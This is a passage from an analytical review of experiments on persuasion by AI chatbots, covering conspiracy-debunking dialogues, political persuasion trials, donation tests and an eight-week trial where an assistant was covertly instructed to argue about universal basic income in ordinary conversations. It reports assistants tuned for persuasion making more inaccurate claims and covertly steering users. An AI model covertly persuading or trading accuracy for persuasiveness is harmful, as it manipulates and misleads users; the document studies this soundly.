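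The choice of theory could also be an unmeasured common cause of the evidence score and the change in belief. The model adjusts for a participant's initial rating but not for the theory she named. Across both studies, belief fell by about 21 points among people who thought the moon landings were a hoax, but did not fall among the 17 who named MK Ultra, a real CIA programme. An assistant has much more evidence to use against a moon hoax than against a programme that existed.

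The researchers could reduce this problem with data they already have. Before writing its first message, the assistant received its instructions, the participant's initial rating, her description of the theory and a summary of it. Her curiosity could influence that message only through what she had written, so adjusting for all of this text would in principle remove the confounding, for the same reason that adjusting for a complete conversation history does. It would not separate the effect of evidence from the effects of whatever else tends to come with it in a message.

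Counting claims gives different results from rating strategies. GPT-4.1 extracted the factual claims from every message, and another model sorted them by type. Across 1,963 conversations, each additional specific, checkable claim was associated with almost no difference in how far belief fell (−0.003 points, interval −0.10 to 0.09). Belief fell 1.5 points more for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of claims about logic, such as the claim that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret. Moral and political claims were associated with smaller falls.

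The two measures conflict because they capture different things. In the standard condition, first messages with more claims tended to have lower evidence scores (a correlation of −0.30). The evidence score seems to reflect how directly a message rebuts the participant rather than how many facts it contains. A mediation analysis of "facts" could therefore find a large indirect effect or none, depending on which measure the researcher chose.

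The randomised conditions give better evidence about whether the number of claims matters. Belief fell by 11.6 points with the inform-only assistant, which made 33 claims per conversation, by 10.9 points with the standard one, which made 26, and by 13.8 points with the concise one, which made 18. Extra claims made no visible difference in this range, although in the political trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to use many facts was the most effective strategy.

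Participants' explanations also suggest that evidence matters. About 35% of participants in the other conditions credited facts, logic or counterarguments, compared with 5% in the no-facts condition. This confirms that participants noticed the difference, but people can be wrong about what changed their minds. Like the strategy scores, their explanations are most useful for choosing what to randomise next.

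### What else an instruction removes

The "no facts" instruction removed more than its label suggests. It barred the assistant from using counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or reason-based persuasion of any kind, but told it to make clear that it thought the theory was false, so the assistant had to disagree without saying why. It used analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and its storytelling score rose by 1.8 SD. For example, it invited one participant who doubted the official account of the Kennedy assassination to consider "the impact of stories and narratives on our lives".

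This is feature bundling in an instruction instead of a message, and the other conditions help separate the features. Shorter replies do not seem to explain the no-facts assistant's weaker effect. It wrote 829 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 for the standard assistant, but the concise assistant wrote only 588 and its effect was not detectably weaker. Coldness does not explain it either, because the no-facts assistant scored about the same on rapport as the standard one. The inform-only and concise assistants scored more than 1 SD lower and still changed beliefs.

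The assistant's evasiveness is harder to rule out as an explanation. When asked about their reaction, 24% of people in the no-facts condition complained that the assistant had strayed off topic or engaged superficially, compared with 4% in the other conditions. They may have wanted evidence, or they may have been irritated that the assistant kept changing the subject, in which case a coherent conversation with few facts would have done better. A trial that randomised specific facts and logical reasoning separately could help settle this, because an assistant told not to use facts could still answer objections with logic.

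The removal was also incomplete. In one no-facts conversation about a secret group that controls society, the assistant still made an argument by asking how a global group could keep a secret for centuries when a few friends find it hard. The participant's belief fell from 75 to 50. If such lapses were common, a conversation without any reasoning would have an even smaller effect than 3.8 points.

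The disclosure and debate conditions have a similar weakness. Participants learned either that the assistant would try to change their minds or that they would be debating it. But both groups also read the standard reminder that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", and the assistant's instructions did not change. The paper concludes that the effect does not depend on apparent neutrality, but a stricter test of that claim would have deleted the reminder.

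Removing one ingredient at a time can also miss ingredients that substitute for each other. Suppose participants keep listening as long as the assistant is either warm or brief. If it starts out both, they would still listen after it lost one of these traits, but would stop if it lost both. Costello and colleagues did not remove ingredients in combination, so their results show only which ingredients can be removed individually without losing the effect.

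### How large a loss could go unnoticed

The comparisons in the first study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. If telling people about the assistant's aim had removed a third of the effect, the study would probably not have detected the reduction.

With the aim disclosed, the dialogue kept an estimated 84% of its effect, with an interval from 49% to 125%. This is good evidence that disclosure does not eliminate the effect, but weak evidence about whether a warning gives users any protection. The interval includes a halving of the effect, which would make a warning well worth having. To have the same 80% chance of detecting the loss of a fifth of the effect, the study would have needed about seven times as many people in each group, or roughly 900 with disclosure and 2,300 without.

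On average, across the six variants that kept the facts, belief fell 0.6 points more than in the standard dialogue (interval −2.1 to 3.3). The changes in these variants therefore do little on average, though one could still weaken the effect while another strengthens it.

The second study, which had larger groups, estimated that its single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect (58% to 101%) and put the probability that the dialogue works better at 97%. The dialogue probably does add something, so "no difference" would be a poor summary, though many readers would interpret the conventional test's p = 0.08 that way.

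The effect of the back-and-forth is less clear. The dialogue contained 44 claims on average and the message 19, so the comparison removes more than half of the claims along with the back-and-forth. The message was also somewhat responsive, like a conversation, because it replied to what the participant had written about her theory. In addition, 5.1% of people dropped out of the dialogue, compared with 0.8% for the message. If everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief, the gap between the two would shrink from 2.9 to 2.2 points. Argyle et al. (2025) likewise found that neither customising a message nor letting people interact with the model was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

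### When the user's messages are the mediator

Users' beliefs about whom they are talking to can also affect how far they are persuaded. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, an earlier debate experiment, provides some evidence of this. Reason reports that participants who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than those who believed they were debating a person. But participants guessed what their opponent was rather than being assigned a belief, so the opponent's fluency could have influenced both the guess and the change of opinion.

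*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, but everyone talked to a language model instructed to argue for the opposite of their initial position.

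People who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also expressed less disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed. Tomaino proposes that participants therefore saw little point in arguing, and so did not rehearse the reasons for their original opinion.

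Here Z is the label, M is how much the participant argues, and Y is the change in opinion. A mediation model would have the curiosity problem in reverse, because stubborn people argue more and change less regardless of the label. So Tomaino and Jung manipulated the mediator directly. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, people argued more and the AI label's advantage shrank. When participants read a message they could not reply to, the label's relative advantage disappeared.

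This is better evidence than a correlation between arguing and opinion change, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms. People who thought they had a human partner may have changed less because they rehearsed their own reasons, or because their objections led the model to make weaker arguments. The one-way message prevents both, so it can't distinguish between them. The model was also instructed to present itself as a person or as an AI, depending on the label. A model playing a person may argue differently, and the label's effect includes any such difference.

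The claim that an advantage disappears also needs its own test. Suppose the AI label adds 4 points in a conversation and 1 point in a one-way message, each with a margin of error of 3 points. Only the first effect is distinguishable from zero, but the difference is 3 points with a margin of about 4.2, so the data would not show that the format matters. Tomaino's account gives the direction of each result but no effect sizes or intervals, so it is hard to judge how much of the label's effect is due to arguing.

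Other experiments suggest the finding may not apply widely. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, randomly described a debunking model to 955 people as either an AI or a human expert, and found no significant difference in how much it lowered their confidence in conspiracy beliefs. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* tested the proposed mediator directly. Participants found the AI label more threatening to their freedom than the human label. They also argued back slightly more against the AI, but this difference was not significant (d = 0.2, p = 0.06).

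The subject matter may explain the disagreement. A debate about exercise has no right answer, so a person's own arguments may matter more than they would against detailed evidence about a conspiracy theory. The human partners also differed. Tomaino's participants thought they were talking to someone like themselves, whom they might hope to persuade, while an expert may seem as hard to persuade as a machine.

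Labels can also matter when people can't argue back. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing view when the message came from an AI than when it came from a person. Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. This doesn't contradict Tomaino's one-way test, because people can be more receptive to a view without changing their opinion. But it suggests that an AI label works through more than one mediator, so an experiment that blocks only arguing would leave the others in place.

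## Political persuasion at scale: randomising models, instructions and speed

Costello and colleagues compared versions of a dialogue, but their samples were too small to detect modest differences. Researchers studying political persuasion have run trials large enough to vary the model, its training and its instructions at the same time.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues, talked to an assistant that argued for the statement, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across all the assistants was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

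### Many response policies in one trial

The software randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions for the model. One instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, and others were to supply facts and evidence, tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Depending on the experiment, the software also randomised which model was used, its *post-training* (the further training a model gets after learning from general text) and whether the model received personal information about the participant.

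Randomising several factors at once yields more information from the same participants. For example, a trial might assign 1,600 people to one of eight instructions, each with or without personalisation. Each of the sixteen combinations would have only 100 people, but the researcher could still compare 800 people who had a personalised conversation with 800 who did not, and use the same 1,600 people to compare the instructions. Two separate trials with the same precision would need 3,200 people. She could also test whether one factor works better in combination with another, and her result would depend less on the quirks of one model or prompt.

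| Lever | Comparison | Extra persuasion, points (95% interval where reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times more computation in training | +1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Reward model, open models | With and without | +2.3 |
| Reward model, developers' own models | With and without | +0.6 |
| Training on persuasive conversations | With and without | +0.3 (not significant) |
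| Information instruction | Against "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) |
| Personalisation | With and without | +0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) |

The *reward model* was a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's views. At each turn the assistant drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for models that companies such as OpenAI had already post-trained. An average over all models would have hidden this difference and depended on how many models of each kind the researchers included.

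Personalisation did little to increase persuasion, despite widespread fears of political microtargeting. The researchers tried three methods, the most elaborate of which used nine pieces of demographic and political information, and none added as much as 1 point. An assistant without a profile of the participant still reads and answers what they write, so the trials measured only the effect of adding information about the participant.

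The estimate for model size needs more caution than the others. The software randomly assigned people to models, but model size was not randomised, and large models differ from small ones in other ways. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave a set of open models identical post-training. Among these, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.8 extra points (1.4 to 2.3). Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, it was associated with 0.3 extra points (−1.2 to 1.9). If the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size, as is thought, size cannot explain the 3.5-point gap between them. Random assignment shows that the newer version persuades more, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the training was responsible.

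The researchers also estimated the combined effect of setting every factor to maximise persuasion. Picking the best of hundreds of combinations would normally exaggerate its effect, because the top result is usually due partly to chance. They therefore used cross-fitting, which predicts each conversation's result using only data from other conversations, and selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed.

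One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the first experiment retained between 36% and 42% of the initial effect. The effect faded much faster than in the conspiracy trials, where the two-month follow-up found no significant return to the old beliefs.

### Factual density and accuracy

The instruction to give information was the most persuasive and also produced the most factual claims. Across the eight instructions, the average number of checkable claims per conversation correlated with persuasion at 0.76, though this estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.05 to 0.99). Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Across all the randomised conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among the models that developers had post-trained.

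This is better evidence than a comparison of individual transcripts, because random assignment gives every instruction the same share of curious people. The differences between instructions are therefore causal, both in the number of claims and in opinion. It does not follow that the claims changed the opinions. Suppose that persuasion depends only on how many of a person's objections the assistant answers, and that claims have no effect at all:

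| Instruction (fictitious data) | Claims | Objections answered | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell stories | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Debate | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Give information | 20 | 5 | 12 |

Persuasion rises by exactly 0.4 points with each additional claim, because an assistant that answers more objections also states more facts. Telling the storytelling assistant to add fifteen irrelevant facts would not make it more persuasive. This is feature bundling again, at the level of whole response policies. More participants or more instructions of the same kind would only make the estimate of the misleading slope more precise.

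Randomising many factors allows a partial check. If only claims persuaded people, and each had about the same effect, every factor that adds claims should produce a similar gain in persuasion per claim. In the second experiment, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output and raised persuasion by 2.3 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 of those points, less than a sixth. The first few claims may well persuade more than later ones, which would narrow the gap, but the reward model probably also selected replies that were better in ways a count of claims does not capture.

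The changes that made the assistants more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 claims and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate under the information instruction and 78% under the others. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

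This does not mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts, because an assistant pushed to produce many claims may run out of true ones. The researchers tested whether falsehoods persuade better by telling one large open model to use fabricated information, which lowered its persuasive effect by a nonsignificant 0.7 points. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected an effect of lying. Among the remaining conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the analysis adjusted for the total number of claims.

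### Voters in three countries and a referee's objection

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied preferences between presidential candidates, which are harder to move than views on a single policy. In late summer 2024, 2,306 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with an assistant that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100 before and after. Two of the paper's referees, Vargiu and Nai (2025), report in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that a conversation moved people 2 to 3 points towards the assistant's candidate. About a third of this shift remained among the 84% who answered again, on average 41 days later.

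The assistants' second goal was to raise turnout among their own candidate's supporters and lower it among the other candidate's. Trump supporters became 2.6 points more likely to vote after talking to the pro-Trump assistant, and Harris supporters became 2.4 points more likely after talking to the pro-Harris one. Neither assistant detectably discouraged the other candidate's supporters from voting. The researchers did not randomise this goal, because it depended on whom the participant already supported, so the trial cannot show what the same assistants would have done without it. The turnout goal may have weakened the main effect by making the assistants' messages less consistent.

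To find out why the assistants worked, Lin and colleagues then had a model score the conversations for 27 strategies and examined which ones were associated with larger changes. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, a referee objected, "Simply observing 'the AI used X strategy' is correlational," and asked for an experiment that randomised the strategies. Lin and colleagues were aware of this problem and had left "address objections" off their list, because an assistant can only address objections that a participant raises, and people who raise many are probably harder to convince.

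The researchers responded by running two more trials, before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, in which they instructed some assistants to avoid a particular strategy. More than 1,500 people took part in Canada and more than 2,100 in Poland. The news service Science in Poland reports that the effects were about three times as large as in the United States. Telling the assistant not to use facts reduced the effect by more than half in Canada and also weakened it substantially in Poland. Telling the Polish assistant not to personalise its arguments made no significant difference, although responding to a person's own concerns had strongly predicted persuasion in the American transcripts. The researchers could not tell whether that correlation was misleading or whether personalisation mattered more in the American election, since it had not strongly predicted persuasion in Canada or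 Poland either.

Results for voting intentions are less uniform than those for candidate preference. In Canada, 9.8 percentage points more people said they would vote for Pierre Poilievre after talking to the assistant that supported him than after talking to the one that supported Mark Carney. Banning the assistants from using facts reduced this difference by 6.9 points (2.9 to 11.0). The ban had no significant effect on intentions to vote for Carney or for either candidate in Poland. Voting intention was an exploratory outcome with wide intervals, so these results do not contradict the findings on candidate preference, but they add little support.

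A different referee pointed out that the assistants had been polite and factual because their instructions told them to be. The Polish trial therefore included an assistant that was given no advice on how to persuade. It used nearly the same strategies and was 1.8 points less persuasive, with an interval from 6.3 points less to 2.7 points more. The similar strategies are good evidence that models argue from facts by default, but the interval is too wide to show that the advice made no difference to persuasiveness.

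In the second round of review, another referee doubted that the no-facts condition removed only facts. Lin and colleagues had adapted its instructions, including the ban on reasoned argument, from a similar condition used by Costello and colleagues, and the referee found it hard to imagine a sensible reply that followed them. Lin and colleagues supplied examples, including one in which the assistant compared Carney to a captain steering through turbulent waters and to a gardener who knows how to keep a garden healthy. They acknowledged that the ban had also sharply reduced other strategies, such as anticipating objections, and had increased storytelling and rapport-building. They called for instructions that change one strategy at a time, and for statistical methods that use the randomly assigned instruction as an instrument.

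The exchange improved the evidence considerably. The original analysis could not distinguish whether some strategies were more persuasive or were used with people who were easier to persuade. The new trials show that an assistant persuades less without evidence and argument, but the trials cannot separate the effect of its vague talk about gardens from the effect of the missing facts.

In all three countries, the assistants arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the other side, but they were not more persuasive. This too is only suggestive evidence about whether inaccurate claims help persuade people, because the candidates differed in much more than the accuracy of their assistants.

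### Champion debaters and a slower assistant

If assistants persuade by producing facts quickly, people should be at a disadvantage however well they argue, because they type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, the software randomly matched participants with a human persuader, an AI model instructed to provide information, or a model that chatted about a non-political topic. A human persuader also has a response policy, so random assignment identifies the difference between the effects of human and AI persuaders.

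The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders to compete against the AI. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research. Later, they gave 43 of these debaters eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They also hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000.

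| Persuader | Effect against unpolitical chat, points (95% interval) | AI's advantage, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

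The last advantage comes from comparing the coached debaters only with the AI models in their own experiment, while the others come from an analysis that pools the experiments. In the first two experiments, slightly fewer people dropped out of conversations with AI than with humans, but the AI's advantage remained positive under trimming bounds.

The second experiment also included a handicapped AI. The ordinary version wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The handicapped one wrote 55 words and waited 92 seconds before replying, close to the debaters' figures in the first experiment. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary version (2.8 to 5.5), and its estimated difference from the coached debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

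Because models follow length limits only loosely, the researchers reset the requested length every day to bring the running average back to the debaters'. If E is the debaters' average, M the AI's average so far and p the share of the sample already collected, the new target is (E − pM)/(1 − p). With a goal of 51 words and an average of 60 at the halfway point, the target for the second half would be 42. The response policy therefore changed during the trial, and the 4.2 points come from a mixture of slightly different assistants. The comparison stays unbiased as long as the software assigns people at random each day, and the assistants differ too little for the mixture to matter much.

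Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the claims made in each conversation. The ordinary AI made about 37 and the handicapped one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That figure is based on 13 group averages, not individual conversations, and the groups differed in much more than their claims. For example, people weren't randomly assigned to be champion debaters or ordinary volunteers. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI's advantage over humans disappeared, but that calculation needs the same assumptions as any other mediation analysis.

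The handicap is stronger evidence because the software imposed it at random, while the models, instructions and kinds of participant stayed the same. The theory could also have failed this test. If the AI's advantage came from better arguments or greater patience, a version that kept these qualities but was limited to 55 words at a time might still have beaten the debaters. It did not, so most of the advantage must come from something the handicap removed.

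It took away several things, however. The AI became slower and briefer at once, and the result is consistent with quite different explanations. If the ordinary AI moves opinion by 14 points and the handicapped one by 10, the two missing versions could have had any of these effects:

| Version | If only length matters | If only delay matters | If both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long messages, no delay (tested) | 14 | 14 | 14 |
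| Short messages, no delay | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Long messages, delay | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Short messages, delay (tested) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Shorter messages contain fewer claims, which is the explanation the researchers favour. But the delay also adds about nine minutes of waiting over a typical six-turn conversation, during which participants can think of counterarguments or lose interest. The handicap also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. The software did not tell participants whom they were talking to, and in Tomaino's experiments people who thought their partner was human changed their minds less. Testing all four combinations of length and delay would separate those two effects, but the number of claims would still vary with length. To isolate the effect of the claims, a researcher would also have to hold length constant, for example by comparing 294-word texts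 that contain few facts with others that contain many.

Participants' ratings fit the researchers' explanation better than the alternatives. The handicap lowered ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much people had learned by about 12 points each, and ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by about half as much. But people may well rate arguments as strong because they have been persuaded.

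One comparison in the same experiment counts against the theory that persuasiveness depends only on the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly 3 to 4.6. The handicapped AI made about 12 claims and persuaded no better than the debaters did. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or they had other strengths that made up for making fewer claims. The number of claims may explain much of the difference in persuasiveness between a fast AI and a slow one without explaining why a good debater is persuasive.

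The count also does not measure whether the claims are true. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. An auditor therefore cannot rely on users' complaints to find an assistant that misinforms them.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, just over two thirds of the participants in the first three experiments rated the same issues again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). Politeness towards the researchers does not easily explain an effect that lasts for months, even a small one. But because most of the effect faded, a 13-point result measured straight after a conversation is weak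 evidence of what someone will think the following year.

### Donations as an outcome

A person can report a new opinion on a slider without acting on it. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm, or to an AI that discussed something else. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years.

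The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the unrelated chat (16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is the effect of being assigned to the AI instead of the canvassers, measured in money rather than points on a scale and including everyone who gave nothing.

Part of the difference arose because the share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to the AI. Among those who donated, the average gift was also 12.9 pence larger. Because the AI also affected who donated, this second figure is not a clean causal effect. If the AI persuaded some reluctant people to give 10 pence each, they would lower the average gift among its donors even if it made everyone else more generous. Comparing average donations across all participants, including those who gave nothing, avoids this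 problem.

The experiment shows that text from an assistant can change what people do with real money, but not that changed beliefs caused the change in behaviour. The AI had different instructions from those in the political trials, and talked about what a single donation achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and on actions were unrelated, so a developer who wants to know about behaviour has to measure it directly. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, from stirring emotion to explaining impact, so the ratings do not isolate any one technique.

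Participants were giving away a pound they had only just received, so the stakes were low. The canvassers also had to work by text. About four and a half months later, participants received another pound and could again donate some of it. Those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (−2.2 to 5.0), so probably no more than about a third of the original difference remained.

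## Eight weeks of covert persuasion: exposure in ordinary use

In the political trials, researchers paid people to discuss a given issue with an assistant that was trying to change their minds. People who use an assistant at home choose their own subjects, and the assistant can argue about a policy only if it finds a chance to bring it up. A trial that guarantees a persuasive conversation therefore measures only part of an assistant's influence.

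### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must receive a message and then accept it. The average effect on an electorate is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its average effect on them. A chatbot that moves opinion by 10 points among the 1% of voters it reaches shifts the average by 0.1 points, while a leaflet that moves opinion by 1 point and reaches half of voters shifts it by 0.5 points.

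To measure acceptance, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting the same policy. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. After five weeks, the effects were still 0.21 and 0.20. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer model did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven more recent models with campaign advertisements on two issues and found that the models did better.

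Chen and colleagues also measured the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements, which led to 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including computing costs. If a conversation raises support by a lasting 5 percentage points, it takes twenty conversations to gain one vote, which costs $74. Offering people $1 to talk lowered the cost per vote to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, lowered it to $48. The researchers estimated that gaining a vote through YouTube advertisements costs $100.

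This ranking depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that 1% of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life, but 100% of the chatbot's would. The 1% was the lowest of twelve experts' estimates for advertisements, which ranged up to 60% and had a median of 14%. With the median, advertisements would gain a vote for about $7, far less than any of the chatbot figures.

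The evidence that few people respond is stronger. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters and got replies from 1.7% of them.

A company that runs a popular assistant could instruct it to slip arguments into users' ordinary conversations, without having to recruit anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this possibility in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

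### A hidden instruction

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. They built their own assistant, which worked much like commercial ones and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another AI could import a file of their preferences. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants small amounts for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. This gave participants time to get used to the assistant, because a familiar assistant may be more persuasive. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

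The researchers then sorted 3,160 active participants into blocks of twenty similar people and randomly divided each block among three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view when the subject fitted | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against the user's view |

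The issue was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Velez and his co-authors chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. The covert assistant argued against UBI with 903 people, most of whom supported it, and for UBI with 519, most of whom opposed it. It was instructed to make the case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where it seemed natural. A second model checked each insertion, and the software deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention of UBI looked forced.

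Participants answered three questions about UBI at the start of the final survey and again after the conversation it included. Comparing the covert group's first answers with those of the control and overt groups gives the effect of the covert assistant. The researchers could combine the control and overt groups because both had used the same unmodified assistant until then. Comparing the second answers of the overt and control groups gives the effect of one open attempt at persuasion.

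### How often the subject came up

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. So they added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and, a week later, put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. By the end, UBI had come up in at least one conversation for 60% of the covert group. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the new features would have taken another eleven weeks.

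All three groups got the same features at the same time, so the comparison between them remains fair even though the trial changed midway. However, the result is the effect of a covert instruction in an assistant that also uses prompts to steer users towards economics. Exposure would have been lower without those prompts.

The covert group had 92,308 conversations, about 65 per person, and the assistant mentioned UBI in 3.4% of them, about two per person. It would have had fewer chances to bring up most other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The paper also cites Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

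These percentages are per conversation, so a person's chance of exposure over many conversations is higher. Someone who has 65 conversations, each with a 0.51% chance of concerning an election, has about a 28% chance of at least one that does. The chance would be lower for most people, because a few politically engaged users probably account for many of these conversations.

### The assignment effect

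Eight weeks with the covert assistant moved people's views on UBI by 0.034 SD in the direction it argued, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.069. Velez and his co-authors call the effect statistically significant because their preregistered one-sided test gives p = 0.025. This is fairly weak evidence that the effect exists, though the interval is strong evidence that any effect is small. The seven weekly surveys taken during the treatment showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear upward trend.

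One overt conversation moved views by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much as the covert assistant did. On the question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert assistant shifted support by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) for the overt conversation. In each group, 81% of participants answered the final survey, so dropout is unlikely to explain the difference.

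### The effect on people who heard the argument

The assignment effect includes people whose assistant never mentioned UBI to them. Comparing the people who were exposed with the rest of the group would bring back confounding, because people who often talk to an assistant about wages and taxes probably differ from people who don't. A safer way to estimate the effect on exposed people is to use the random assignment as an *instrument* for exposure, since the assignment doesn't depend on what people are like.

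Participants fall into different types according to what would happen to them under each assignment. *Compliers* would hear the argument if they drew the covert assistant and otherwise not. Other people would never hear it, because they only ask about recipes, and a few would hear it either way, because they would ask an ordinary assistant for the case against UBI. For these last two types, assignment makes no difference to exposure. If it also makes no difference to their beliefs, the whole assignment effect must come from the compliers:

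assignment effect = share of compliers × complier average effect

Here exposure means having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Among people who took the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share with such a conversation by 51 percentage points, so about 51% were compliers. Dividing the effect of assignment, 0.034 SD, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD among compliers. The paper reports 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

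This calculation needs two assumptions in addition to random assignment. The *exclusion restriction* says that assignment changes beliefs only through exposure, as the researchers define it. This may be slightly wrong, since some people saw only a hedged mention of UBI that did not count as an argument, and the instruction could have changed the assistant's answers about welfare even when it didn't mention UBI. If these influences moved beliefs in the assigned direction, the true effect of the persuasive conversations is smaller than 0.068.

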